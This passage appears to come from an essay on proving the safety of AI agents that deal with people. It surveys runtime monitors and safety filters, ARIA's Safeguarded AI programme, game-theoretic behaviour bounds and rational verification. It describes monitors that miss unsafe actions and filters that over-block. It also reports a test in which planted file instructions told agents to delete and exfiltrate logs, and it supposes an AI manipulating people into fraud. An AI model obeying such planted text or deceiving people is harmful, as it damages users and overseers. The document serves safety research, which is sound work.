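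No single customer can show that a probabilistic model is wrong. If the model gives a 12% chance of giving up, ε is at least the difference between 12% and the true probability. Measuring that difference to within 0.00001 would take about four billion customers for each reply. An ε of 0.01 is achievable, but the guarantee over a thousand replies is then only about 0.004%.

Past data also have to resemble the future. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on tests alone. In their example, a self-driving car's million safe miles may mean little if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The same caution applies to ε, because the shop would have to estimate it from the same kind of test.

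Their remedies are to use a runtime monitor with a trustworthy backup, much like ModelPlex, and to authorise the AI only for a limited period. With an ε of 0.001, the guarantee is 90% over 100 replies, compared with 37% over 1,000. Ten 100-reply periods in a row still give 37%, unless the shop uses the breaks to find and repair the model's errors.

### Would a dangerous AI prove that good models exist?

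One objection to the whole approach is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer, in part, that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans very reliably. If AI systems can become that capable, they argue, it is reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible too.

This counts somewhat against the view that human affairs are unpredictable in principle. If an AI could reliably talk shops into paying false claims, something about shops would have to be predictable. However, a plan can succeed with much less knowledge than a safety proof requires. Suppose an AI sends a fraudulent message to 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of falling for it. The chance that at least one person does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 99.99%, and the AI doesn't need to know who it will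 be. A proof that nobody will fall for the message has to be right about all 1,000 people. The AI can also adjust to how people respond, while a proof made in advance has to cover every possible response.

The argument also doesn't guarantee that people could read the model. If a capable AI predicts people well but nobody understands how, its developers have a Level 1 simulator. The argument doesn't cover systems too weak to plan, either. The refund agent could break R2 with one badly worded sentence, without predicting anything.

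Dalrymple and colleagues reply more convincingly in the same passage that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. The shop's randomised comparison of two replies, for example, has no equations for customers, but it still assumes that next month's customers will resemble this month's.

They also suggest that a world model may be easier to understand than the AI's own decision rule, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strong player's strategy, but they regard this as an empirical question for each domain. In customer service, the decision rule is probably easier to understand. An agent with twenty approved replies could have a decision rule that fits on a page, but a world model would still have to describe the complicated behavior of its customers.

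### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led at first. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. It funded theorists to write modelling languages that, in the words of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on their projects, "soundly over approximate" an application. This means that the model allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more, as the nondeterministic treatment of people does. For applications, ARIA suggested energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, and *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to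 develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine British teams took part.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned phase of the programme in which it would have paid a dedicated team to develop machine-learning capabilities. It put the £18 million set aside for that phase into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now expected many of the capabilities the team would have developed to arrive soon anyway. Nora Ammann has succeeded him as programme director, and he remains as technical advisor. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she repeats his reason for the change and adds that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely.

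ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency again gives rapid AI progress as the reason and says it wants to work where the need is most urgent. None of these reasons concerns how hard it is to model people, so the change is not evidence about that either way.

Still, the first applications will not test the framework on people. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), covers only "pure cyber", meaning attacks carried out by sending bits through wires. ARIA argues that this limit makes the attack surface bounded and, in principle, possible to describe completely. The call excludes social engineering, in which the attacker deceives a person, and ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. For the shop,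 work of this kind could stop an attacker from forging a manager's approval, but not from phoning the manager and talking her into giving it. ARIA is now funding eight of these projects with £22 million.

People do appear in the thesis's longer-term ambitions. Its appendix lists 39 example applications, most of them in software, hardware and machinery. Those that plainly involve people include robots in human environments, healthcare delivery and triage, clinical trials, and epidemics and the measures against them. In these, a model mainly needs to represent where people are, how many need treatment, or how a disease spreads among them. None of the examples involves an agent that talks to people and might change their minds.

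Ammann sets out a form of requirement that would suit R2: an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The shop's weaker version of R2, with its limit of one percentage point, takes much the same form. She also expects that models in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, where causes are uncertain, may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". Consistency is a considerably weaker target, because a consistent model can still be wrong about people.

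One of the earlier projects took a more modest approach to modelling an organisation. According to ARIA, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. Staff who follow a procedure can describe it and correct the modeller's mistakes.

### Cheaper proofs

Verification is advancing much faster than the modelling of people. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. Language models produced verified programs for 82% of its tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and for 27% in the proof language Lean. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how its model Claude proved security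 properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A small, separate program can check such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

These proofs are about code, whose behaviour a verifier can derive from the code itself. For the refund agent, easier proofs would let the shop examine many more assumptions about customers and learn which of them matter, but not which are true. Ammann notes that when proving becomes easy, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

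*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research priorities but says they "remain challenging to construct". It adds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier AI systems behave. The document came out of a 2025 conference in Singapore, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed research priorities.

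### Learning the model and checking it together

A more recent paper, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026), proposes that an agent learn its world model and verify it at the same time. The agent would build a simplified model of its surroundings from experience and pass it to a model checker. The resulting certificate would cover whether the agent meets its specification in the model and how far the model may be from reality. The agent would keep updating its estimate of that distance as it works, so the proposal is an attempt to measure something like ε during use.

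Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse without hitting workers or other robots. After training mostly in the main corridor, it discovers a shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has hardly ever been there and has not seen the forklifts that use it. In general, an agent that looks for the best option will favor places where the model is too optimistic, so the model's error rate there can be far higher than its average. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until the agent has enough data.

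He draws on a method called safe policy improvement to decide when the agent may change its behaviour. The agent keeps every world model that is consistent with its data, and it adopts a new policy only if performance would not get worse in any of them. Suppose that 12% of the shop's customers drop valid claims after the current reply, a figure the shop knows well. The agent tries a new reply on 200 customers, and 20 of them (10%) drop valid claims. The data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 14%, so the new reply is worse in some of the remaining models, and the agent keeps the old one. If the rate is still 10% after 10,000 customers, the range narrows to between 9.4% and 10.6%, and the agent can switch. The method guarantees only that the new reply is no worse than the old one, which may itself be persuading customers to give up money they are owed.

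Delgrange suggests that when the agent meets something new, a language model could write a new world model as a program, which a verifier would check and send back for correction. The check can find contradictions and violations of the specification, but the agent has to act in the new situation and collect more data to find out whether the program describes it correctly. In a warehouse, the agent can do this slowly and stop if a worker comes near, but when it tests a model on customers, they may lose their refunds.

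Delgrange presents all this as a research agenda. He notes that existing estimates of a learned model's error tend to assume that the data come from a fixed source or that the agent has already explored every state. A refund agent that composes its own replies meets neither condition, since nearly every message it writes is new. The kind of verifier he describes would have to mark most of those messages as uncertified, so the agent could send only replies the shop has already tested.

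## People as opponents with limited moves

If nobody can predict what a customer will do, a shop can try to prove that its agent stays safe whatever she does. The proofs about robots and aircraft already allow for any direction a pedestrian might take and anything a pilot might do in the first few seconds. Game theory extends this method to a whole conversation by treating the person as an opponent who picks the most damaging action available at every turn. An agent that is safe against this opponent is safe against anyone who takes only the actions the proof covers, and nobody has to estimate how likely each action is.

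According to Bajcsy and Fisac, such a model also has the advantage of giving unusual people the same weight as typical ones. They think it is harder to misuse for manipulation, too, because it does not record which responses are likely. The drawback is that somebody has to state what the opponent cannot do.

### An attacker who controls the network

Computer security has worked this way for decades. A security protocol is an agreed exchange of messages, such as the one a bank uses to check who is asking for a payment. To analyse a protocol, researchers usually assume the attacker that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983. *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014) lists the assumptions. Every message passes through the attacker, who can read, alter or redirect it. But the attacker can decrypt a message only with the right key, can build new messages only from keys and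 messages they already have, and cannot break the cryptography by statistical or other means.

The Dolev–Yao attacker controls the whole network. No real attacker does, as *Non-collaborative Attackers and How and Where to Defend Flawed Security Protocols* (2014) points out, but the assumption is still useful because a protocol that is secure against this attacker is also secure against weaker ones. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to protocols that AI agents use to make payments. A successful proof in that analysis covers every run the model allows.

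Suppose the refund agent's manager sends approvals to the payment software as digitally signed messages. A Dolev–Yao attacker cannot forge the signature, but can copy the approval for one £400 refund and send it again, so a proof of R1 against this attacker will fail unless each approval carries a number that the software accepts only once. The designer doesn't have to guess whether any real customer would think of copying an approval.

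The limits on what the attacker can do are mathematical and the same for every attacker. A proof of R2 also needs a limit on what customers can do, but that limit does not follow from mathematics.

### The human–AI game

Bajcsy and Fisac generalize this approach to interactions between people and AI systems. In one example, a chatbot helps a child prepare food. Telling the child to take a bowl does no immediate harm, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. To reply safely, the chatbot has to look several steps ahead and specify a microwave-safe bowl.

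Their model tracks three states: the state of the world, such as an account balance; the person's beliefs and intentions, which the AI cannot see; and the AI's internal state z, which represents everything it has learned so far. In a chatbot, z could be the neural network's encoding of the conversation. At each turn the AI takes an action a, the person takes an action u, and all three states may change. The AI has direct access only to z, so the analysis uses z and a learned world model that predicts the next state z′.

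The behaviour bound B(z) is the set of actions that the designer assumes the person can take in situation z. It may contain every possible action or exclude some. For instance, a designer might assume that people do not knowingly harm themselves.

The failure set contains every state z in which the AI judges that one of the person's critical needs may have been violated. Designers can define this set by writing rules, extracting common-sense hazards from a language model, or having the AI learn an individual's needs from feedback and behaviour. A margin function ℓ(z) measures the distance to failure and is negative inside the failure set.

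The game is zero-sum, so whatever the AI gains in safety, the opponent loses. The AI chooses a policy π to keep the margin as large as possible, and the opponent chooses a policy ρ, within the behaviour bound, to make it as small as possible. The safety value function is the smallest margin that ever occurs when both play as well as they can:

V(z) = max over π, min over ρ, of the minimum over time of ℓ.

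If V(z) is zero or more, some policy keeps the AI out of the failure set for good. If it is negative, the opponent can force a failure. Leaving aside the AI's other observations, V obeys an equation that looks one turn ahead:

V(z) = max over a, min over u in B(z), of min{ℓ(z), V(z′)}.

A safety filter applies this idea using a fallback policy that aims only to avoid failure, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after a proposed action, and a rule for replacing actions that fail the check. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the monitor classifies the starting state as safe under the fallback, the filtered AI never enters the failure set, whatever the underlying AI proposes and whatever the person does within the behaviour bound. As with the braking car, this is because the filter allows an action only if the fallback would still work afterwards, so the next turn also begins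 with a safe option.

The theorem covers only failures that the AI infers. Bajcsy and Fisac note that a chatbot may not detect the psychological harm a racist remark does to a user. Likewise, if a customer reads a discouraging reply and closes the window, the refund agent may break R2 without entering its failure set. The result also depends on a learned world model and on the monitor correctly predicting whether the fallback will work.

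Their full one-turn equation has another weakness, because it averages over what the AI might observe next. If margins of +£50 and −£10 are equally likely, the average is +£20 even though half the cases are failures. A worst-case proof would have to take the minimum over these observations too. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned systems to offer only statistical assurance for the foreseeable future.

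### An account with £300 to protect

Suppose an account holds £500 and must not fall below £300. A shopping agent and its user both spend from it, and three turns remain. In each turn the agent acts first, and the user may then spend up to £40 unprompted. The worst she can do is to spend £40 every time, or £120 in all. The agent can therefore spend at most

500 − 300 − 120 = £80

over the three turns. With a balance of x, n turns left and a bound of b per turn, the safety value is V = x − 300 − nb, and the fallback is to spend nothing.

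If the agent proposes a £100 purchase, the monitor computes 80 − 100 = −20 and the filter blocks it. A £50 purchase passes and leaves a margin of £30. If the user then spends £40, the balance is £410 with two turns left, and the margin is still 410 − 300 − 80 = £30. If she spends only £10, the margin rises to £60, so the agent can spend more whenever the user spends less than the maximum.

At £70 a turn, V is 500 − 300 − 210 = −£10. No agent policy is safe, because the user can break the limit even if the agent buys nothing. At £66 a turn, the agent still has £2 to spend. The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed bound on the user's spending. If the designer assumes £40 a turn and the agent spends the £80 this allows, but the user spends £70 a turn, the account ends at £210.

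The bound can also depend on what the agent says. Suppose an advertisement for a sale would raise the most she might spend from £40 to £60 a turn. Sending it would reduce the margin from £80 to £20 (£200 − £180), so the filter has to treat the message like a £60 purchase. This includes persuasion in the proof, but somebody has to know that the message adds £20 a turn to the bound.

### Training a filter on consequences

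In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues built filters of this kind for language agents. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, by reinforcement learning in simulators, scoring it on how close each run came to failure. The trained model monitors an agent's actions and proposes replacements.

They tested it in three settings. In the driving task, an agent reads a text description of a car's position and steers it past two obstacles to a goal. In the shopping task, an agent has to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. In the driver-assistance task, the model gives written advice to a simulated driver, who steers. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, plays two versions of the driver. One has no special instructions, and the other follows advice only if it sounds urgent and otherwise does the opposite.

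| Task | Who plays the person | Trained model: success / failure | Comparison: success / failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Nobody | 77.3% / 18.8% | GPT-4o: 31.7% / 68.2% |
| Shopping | Nobody; the budget is fixed | 7 / 1 of 8 carts | GPT-4o: 7 / 1 of 8 carts |
| Advice at every step | Ordinary driver | 84.9% / 15.1% | Untrained adviser: 82.4% / 16.6% |
| Advice at every step | "Urgent" driver | 53.3% / 46.5% | Untrained adviser: 42.9% / 56.7% |
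| Advice only when the monitor intervenes | Ordinary driver | 64.2% / 25.4% | No adviser: 44.9% / 54.7% |
| Advice only when the monitor intervenes | "Urgent" driver | 41.6% / 57.1% | No adviser: 26.4% / 67.8% |

In the driving task, a filter that saw the car's true position succeeded in 85.2% of runs and failed in 13.2%, so the trained model came fairly close to what was achievable from text. Pandya and colleagues also compared the trained model with models trained to judge one action at a time. This method failed in 55.6% of runs with a language model as the judge and in 16.2% with the full-information filter as the judge, but such a judge is seldom available.

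They also used the trained model as a filter for other driving agents and compared it with LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail retrained for driving. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate because it stopped the simulation whenever it detected danger, but the agents it guarded reached the goal no more often than unprotected ones. Their filter had the highest success rate with all three agents. These results support the case for pairing a monitor with a fallback, since a moving car cannot simply refuse to act.

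The shopping result is much weaker evidence. The experiment used only eight starting carts, and GPT-4o did equally well without special training. A cart counted as a success if it was under budget, whatever the agent removed, so the experiment does not show whether the customer would have wanted what was left.

In the driver-assistance task, the adviser's prompt included the correct steering action and the fact that the urgent driver would respond only to urgency. The adviser therefore only had to learn how to phrase the advice. Even so, almost half the runs with the urgent driver failed.

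The trained filter has no formal guarantee, and Pandya and colleagues do not claim one. The training equation uses the AI's best action but not the person's worst-case action. The simulated driver is part of the environment, so even a perfectly trained filter would be safe only with drivers who respond as this one does. Fitting the filter to one driver also removes the protection against manipulation that Bajcsy and Fisac hoped for, since the model learned which wording influences that driver.

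The monitor was not accurate enough for the theorem to apply either. In the driving task, it flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback failed to recover. It was rarely too cautious, rejecting 1% of the actions after which the best fallback could have kept the car safe.

### The cost of assuming the worst

A real worst-case filter tends to have the opposite problem: it blocks too much. If a shop assumes that any customer may be lying, its filter will turn away honest customers too. The opponent in the account example spends her own money just to make the agent fail, which hardly any user would do. People who have their own aims need to be modeled differently.

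*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) measures this drawback in a simulation of a car and a person crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian, who moves along the road at up to 2 m/s in either direction, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 m/s in one direction. A filter that always allowed for any of these movements kept 77.7% of 1,000 trials safe, but the car finished its task within ten seconds in only 37.6%.

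The alternative is to narrow the bound as the car gathers evidence. The car starts with several hypotheses about who the person is and where they are going, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as the person moves. When a hypothesis falls below a threshold (20% for the type of person), the filter stops allowing for movements that only this hypothesis permits. If the car becomes confident that the person is a pedestrian, for example, it no longer has to keep clear of somebody moving at 8 m/s. With this filter, 94.3% of trials were safe and the car completed 99.8% of tasks.

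In theory, a filter that guards against a wider range of human behaviour should be at least as safe as one that guards against less, wherever safety is possible. But both filters are neural networks that only approximate the solution, and the approximation may be worse for the wider range because that problem is harder to solve. The comparison therefore shows that narrowing the bound on human behaviour helps in practice, but not that it makes a proof stronger.

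The guarantee for the narrowed bound holds only if every action the person takes falls inside it. In a separate test of 20,000 trials, this condition failed in 475, and 338 of those (71%) were unsafe. Of the 19,525 trials where it held, 100 (about 0.5%) were unsafe. The opponent in these trials was a program trained to cause collisions, and it learned to move in ways that kept the car from identifying whom it was facing.

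Hu then trained a classifier to predict where the inference would fail, and used the filter only in the remaining situations. This raised the certified safety level from 97.3% to 99.2% while excluding about 5% of starting situations. The certificate is statistical and applies to one fixed opponent. It also assumes that the filter does not change the distribution of interactions. Hu acknowledges that this assumption may fail when the car's actions strongly influence the person.

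The 20% threshold would be a bad choice for the refund agent. If 3% of customers lie, the probability that a customer is lying starts below the threshold, so the filter would ignore fraud from the beginning. Even with a lower threshold, a liar who tells an ordinary story will soon look honest.

Excessive caution can also come from the way a filter represents the world. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared filters in a simulated task where a planner had to reach a goal without touching a block or a wall. Filters that used the planner's learned representation refused many safe actions and kept the planner from reaching most goals. A filter with a separate representation, trained for safety, prevented most of the contacts and let the planner reach as many goals as it did with no filter. The comparison covered only one simulated environment, but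 it suggests that better engineering can remove some of the excess caution without new assumptions about people.

Some of it may be unavoidable. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study a game between a defender, an attacker and an AI that gives public advice. They prove that helping the defender this way involves a fundamental trade-off. The shop has a similar problem. An agent that explains exactly which evidence a refund needs helps honest customers, as R2 requires, but also teaches dishonest ones what to fake, which threatens R3.

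### Filters for tool calls and companion chatbots

Two proposals from autumn 2026 still assume the worst case, but only within a small, explicit model. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat the language model as the opponent. An engineer describes the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, and lists the possible results of each tool call. Logs of past runs give the frequency of each result, with a margin for sampling error. From this model, a program calculates the highest probability of irreversible harm that any agent could cause, and forbids actions until that probability is low enough.

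They tested one such filter in a simulated file system with a scripted agent and three small language models, each at two settings. Some files contained hidden instructions to delete production logs and email them out. Without the filter, up to 84.7% of an agent's runs ended in harm. With it, none of 1,050 runs did, although the logs it relied on contained no examples of this harm. One model also succeeded more often with the filter, in 38.7% of runs instead of 3.3%, because a blocked call made it go back for a confirmation it had skipped.

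The list of possible results serves as the behaviour bound. Adding results that never happen only makes the filter more cautious, but leaving out one that can happen breaks the guarantee. Baheri and Wei note that a filter that always halts is "safe and useless". They exclude environments that respond differently depending on which agent is acting. That suits a file system, which deletes a file whoever asks, but it can rule out a customer, who may treat a polite agent differently from a brusque one.

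The shop could try this with its twenty approved replies, listing "keeps the claim" and "drops the claim" as the possible results. Suppose it plans for 10,000 observations of each reply, and 12% of customers drop their claims after one particular reply. By Baheri and Wei's formula, the filter must allow for a drop rate of about 13.8%, with 95% confidence across all twenty replies. But the calculation also assumes that the listed facts capture everything relevant about the conversation so far. A customer who has already had two discouraging replies may react differently to a third.

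*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) applies a similar idea to companion chatbots. It divides a user's relationship with the chatbot into five stages, from using it as a tool to replacing human relationships with it. The chatbot chooses among five kinds of reply, from encouraging companionship to directing the user towards other people. The chatbot may give a reply only if some plan starting with that reply keeps the risk of reaching the last stage below a limit over the next eight turns. The plan must meet this limit under each of three models of the user.

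Always choosing the reply with the highest helpfulness score, which the researchers had assigned, led to the harmful stage in 99.8% of simulated 30-turn conversations. With a 5% limit and two-turn plans, the filtered chatbot reached that stage in 2.7% of conversations, with a helpfulness of 0.67 out of 1. Planning seven turns ahead reduced this to 0.2%, with a helpfulness of 0.62. Always choosing the safest plan led to no harm, but helpfulness fell to about 0.25. With two-turn plans, no reply met the limit in 5.1% of turns.

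The three user models differ from a standard profile by at most 25%. Picano and Niyato found no published figure for one input to that profile, the chance per turn that a user moves up a stage after a neutral reply, so they chose 6% themselves. Varying that by 25% gives a range of 4.5% to 7.5%, which excludes a user with a 12% chance. They acknowledge that they still need to check the model against long-term data from real users.

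### Justifying a behaviour bound

Bounds on what people can do physically are fairly easy to defend. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes filters, trained against a simulated adversary, that keep a four-legged robot upright while people pull hard on it. Engineers can measure how hard people pull. R2 needs a bound on what customers come to believe and decide, which is much harder to measure.

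One approach is to list the mistakes that people make. Researchers who study security procedures with human steps write rules for errors such as entering a password on a fake site. *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (2025) describes earlier models that distinguish untrained, infallible and fallible people. It adds a richer set of errors and examines how one person's error can spread to other participants even without an attacker. Anyone can inspect such a list and add a missing error they observe. But a list is harder to write for misleading sentences, which can take any number of forms, than for procedures, which have a limited number of steps to get wrong.

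Bajcsy and Fisac suggest asking a language model for varied responses that a person might give. This is a good way to find responses that a designer has overlooked, but it cannot show that the set is complete, and a single missing response can invalidate a worst-case proof. Even if the model produced every response as often as real people do, 1,000 samples would have about a 90% chance of missing one that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

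Assuming that people act sensibly is risky too, as the airline pilots who did not respond to collision warnings show.

A monitor can check the bound while the agent is running, but the warning may come too late. Suppose the user with £500 in her account spends £70 in the first turn, when the proof allowed £40. Even if the agent spends nothing, two more turns like that take her balance from £430 to £290. The bank could enforce the bound by having its software cap her spending at £40 a turn, but the shop has no comparable way to limit how much a reply discourages a customer.

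## People who pursue their own interests

Most of the shop's customers want their refund, or £40 that isn't theirs, with as little trouble as possible. They aren't trying to make its agent fail, and they don't act at random. A proof that relies on this can ignore behaviour that serves nobody's aims, and so avoid much of a worst-case filter's caution. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) argues for this approach in systems that include autonomous robots or human users. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, go further and treat what a system does when somebody chooses irrationally as irrelevant. But such a proof has to assume that people's aims are known and that people act on them.

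### The refund game

R3, the limit on fraud, suits this approach best. Suppose again that the shop sells 100,000 orders a year, now at £40 each and each to a different customer. Of these customers, 8,000 have a valid claim, and any of the other 92,000 could file a false one. The agent cannot tell valid claims from false ones by reading them. It can audit a claim, which costs the shop £8 and always exposes a lie. The shop then refuses the refund and closes the account, which bothers the customer as much as losing £60.

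| | Agent audits | Agent pays without auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claim | Customer gets the £40 she is owed; shop spends £8 | Customer gets the £40 she is owed |
| False claim | Customer loses £60; shop spends £8 | Customer gains £40; shop loses £40 |

If the agent audits a random share q of claims, a false claim earns on average

40(1 − q) − 60q = 40 − 100q,

so cheating stops paying at q = 40%. At 45% it loses the customer £5 on average. If all customers see the payoffs this way, none of them cheats, and R3 holds at a cost of 3,600 audits, or £28,800 a year. The shop does not need to know how many of its customers are honest.

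The agent does need to keep auditing. Once nobody cheats, every audit wastes £8, and a manager will be tempted to stop. Suppose the shop audits only when that saves money, which is when more than 8/40 = 20% of claims are false. If the game then settles, it settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. At this equilibrium, the agent audits 40% of claims and 20% of all claims are false, so there are 2,000 false claims and 8,000 valid ones. The agent pays 1,200 of the false claims, which is 1.2% of sales, so R3 fails. Software has an advantage over a manager because the shop can write the 45% audit rate into the agent's code and prove that the code keeps to it, much as it can prove R1.

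The £60 is harder to establish. The next table shows what happens if the shop keeps auditing 45% of claims but has misjudged its customers.

| Customer's situation | Audit rate at which cheating stops paying | Average gain she expects from a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| As the shop assumed | 40% | −£5 |
| She would also be ashamed, so being caught costs her £120 | 25% | −£32 |
| She can open a new account, so being caught costs her £10 | 80% | +£17.50 |
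| She believes that the agent audits only 20% of claims | 40% | +£20 |

A speedometer that read 2% low added less than two metres to the braking car's stopping distance, but here the conclusion changes abruptly. If being caught costs customers slightly less than £49 instead of £60, cheating pays at the 45% rate, and all 92,000 customers in the model cheat. Real customers differ, so the change would be more gradual in practice, but R3 leaves little margin. If only 3,000 customers know how to open a new account and all of them cheat, the agent pays 1,650 false claims, or 1.65% of sales.

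### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

Gutierrez and colleagues automate this kind of reasoning, which they call rational verification. Each player has a goal written in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A customer's goal might be "eventually I receive a refund". The property to check is written in the same logic, such as "always, a payment above £100 follows an approval". Their tool, EVE, takes a model of the system, the players' goals and the property, and determines whether the property holds in some Nash equilibrium or in every one.

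Whether a proof covers some equilibrium or every equilibrium matters for safety. Suppose the shop gives the agent a budget of 3,600 audits a year instead of a fixed rate. If nobody cheats, there are 8,000 claims, the agent audits 45% of them, and cheating does not pay. That is an equilibrium, and R3 holds in it. But if more than 1,000 customers cheat, the audit rate falls below 40% and the others gain by cheating too. If everyone claims, the agent audits 3.6% of claims and a false one earns £36.40 on average. That is also an equilibrium, and the payoffs don't determine which one the shop will get. The design would therefore pass a check that R3 holds in some equilibrium, but fail a check that it holds in every equilibrium.

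A game can also have no equilibrium. Suppose a shop's agent must audit either every claim or none. Customers stay honest while it audits, so the shop stops auditing. Customers then start to cheat, and the shop starts auditing again. Only random auditing breaks this cycle. Players in EVE follow deterministic strategies, so a game with such a cycle has no equilibrium there, and any property holds in "every" equilibrium because there are none. EVE can check whether an equilibrium exists, and a user should run that check before trusting a result about every equilibrium.

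When players' goals are written in linear temporal logic, as is standard, just deciding whether an equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete. The time needed can grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem. That is about 4 billion at n = 5 and 18 billion billion at n = 6. Some versions are easier. According to *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022), if players care about their average payoff over time, deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies a property written in this logic is PSPACE-complete, the same class as ordinary model checking for the logic.

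These results also assume that every player can see everything that happens. Gutierrez and colleagues note that with hidden information and more than two players, the problem becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Even a shop with two customers and an agent that cannot see who is lying falls into this class. Some games in the class are still easy. The refund game is one, but only because all its customers are alike.

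### Seven households sharing power

PRISM-games extends the model checker PRISM to games that involve chance. It builds every state the game can reach and then computes what the players can achieve from each, as *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) describes. The original version, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, divided the players into a coalition and everyone else, and calculated what the coalition could guarantee against the rest. The tool now also supports equilibria.

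PRISM's case study *Microgrid Demand Side Management* examines two to seven households that share a local electricity supply for three days. At each step, a manager contacts a random household, which may have a task to run, such as a load of washing. The cost of running a task for one step equals the number of tasks running at that step, so the total cost of the step is the square of that number. Under an agreed protocol, a household starts its task at once if the cost is below a limit, and otherwise only with a fixed probability. Earlier simulations had shown that this protocol reduces peak demand if every household follows it.

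Model checking showed that a household could guarantee itself a better expected value by ignoring the limit than by cooperating, and so could a small group. The researchers then allowed the manager to cancel one task per step whenever the cost exceeded the limit. Cooperation then became the best choice for an individual household, and small groups could no longer guarantee themselves more by breaking the agreement. A household that expects the manager to be lenient might still ignore the limit, because the calculation covers only what a household can be sure of getting.

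This is an improvement on simulation, which had tested the protocol only with households that followed it. But the model grew from 5,302 states with two households to 6,241,312 with seven, and the largest took about 16 minutes to build and check. This method could not model 100,000 customers individually. The households' aims were also part of the model, and PRISM-games can find the best way to pursue an aim but cannot check whether real households have it.

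### Rules that need less knowledge of people

Choosing the audit rate required knowing how much customers mind losing an account. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, tries to choose the rules of an interaction so that the result depends as little as possible on such knowledge. Its strongest common standard is strategy-proofness, which means that no participant can do better by lying than by reporting the truth, whatever the others do. A participant then has no reason to guess what the others want or whether they are rational.

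The best-known example is deferred acceptance, which cities such as Boston and New York use to assign pupils to schools. Pupils and schools rank each other, and each pupil applies to her first choice. Each school provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. A school can drop a pupil it is holding if one it ranks higher applies. Places become final when there are no more rejections.

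Suppose North and South have one place each. Ana and Ben both prefer North, and Cal prefers South. North ranks Ben above Ana, and South ranks Ana above Cal. In the first round, North provisionally accepts Ben and rejects Ana, while South provisionally accepts Cal. Ana then applies to South, which drops Cal for her. Because South's first decision was provisional, Ana lost nothing by trying North first and had no reason to pretend that she preferred South. If South had given Cal its place for good in the first round, Ana would have ended up with nothing, and she would have done better to pretend.

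The theorem still assumes that applicants want the places they prefer, which is a very weak assumption about people. It also assumes that they act on those preferences.

### One list in five

Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, found a way to check. In 2014, Israel's graduate programmes in psychology adopted a version of deferred acceptance that two of them had proposed. Some programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. The scholarships were prestigious, unconditional and worth at least 8,000 shekels (about $2,000) a year, so almost anyone willing to take the place without a scholarship should have ranked the version with the scholarship higher.

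No programme would see applicants' lists, and every email from the matching system advised applicants to rank truthfully and told them that anything else could only hurt them. The website answered questions about truthful ranking, and a warning appeared if an applicant ranked only one version of a place.

Over two years, 704 lists included the unfunded version of a place that was also offered with funding. Of these, 137 (19.5%) either ranked the funded version lower or left it out. This count is a minimum, because it misses any applicant who put her second-favourite programme first.

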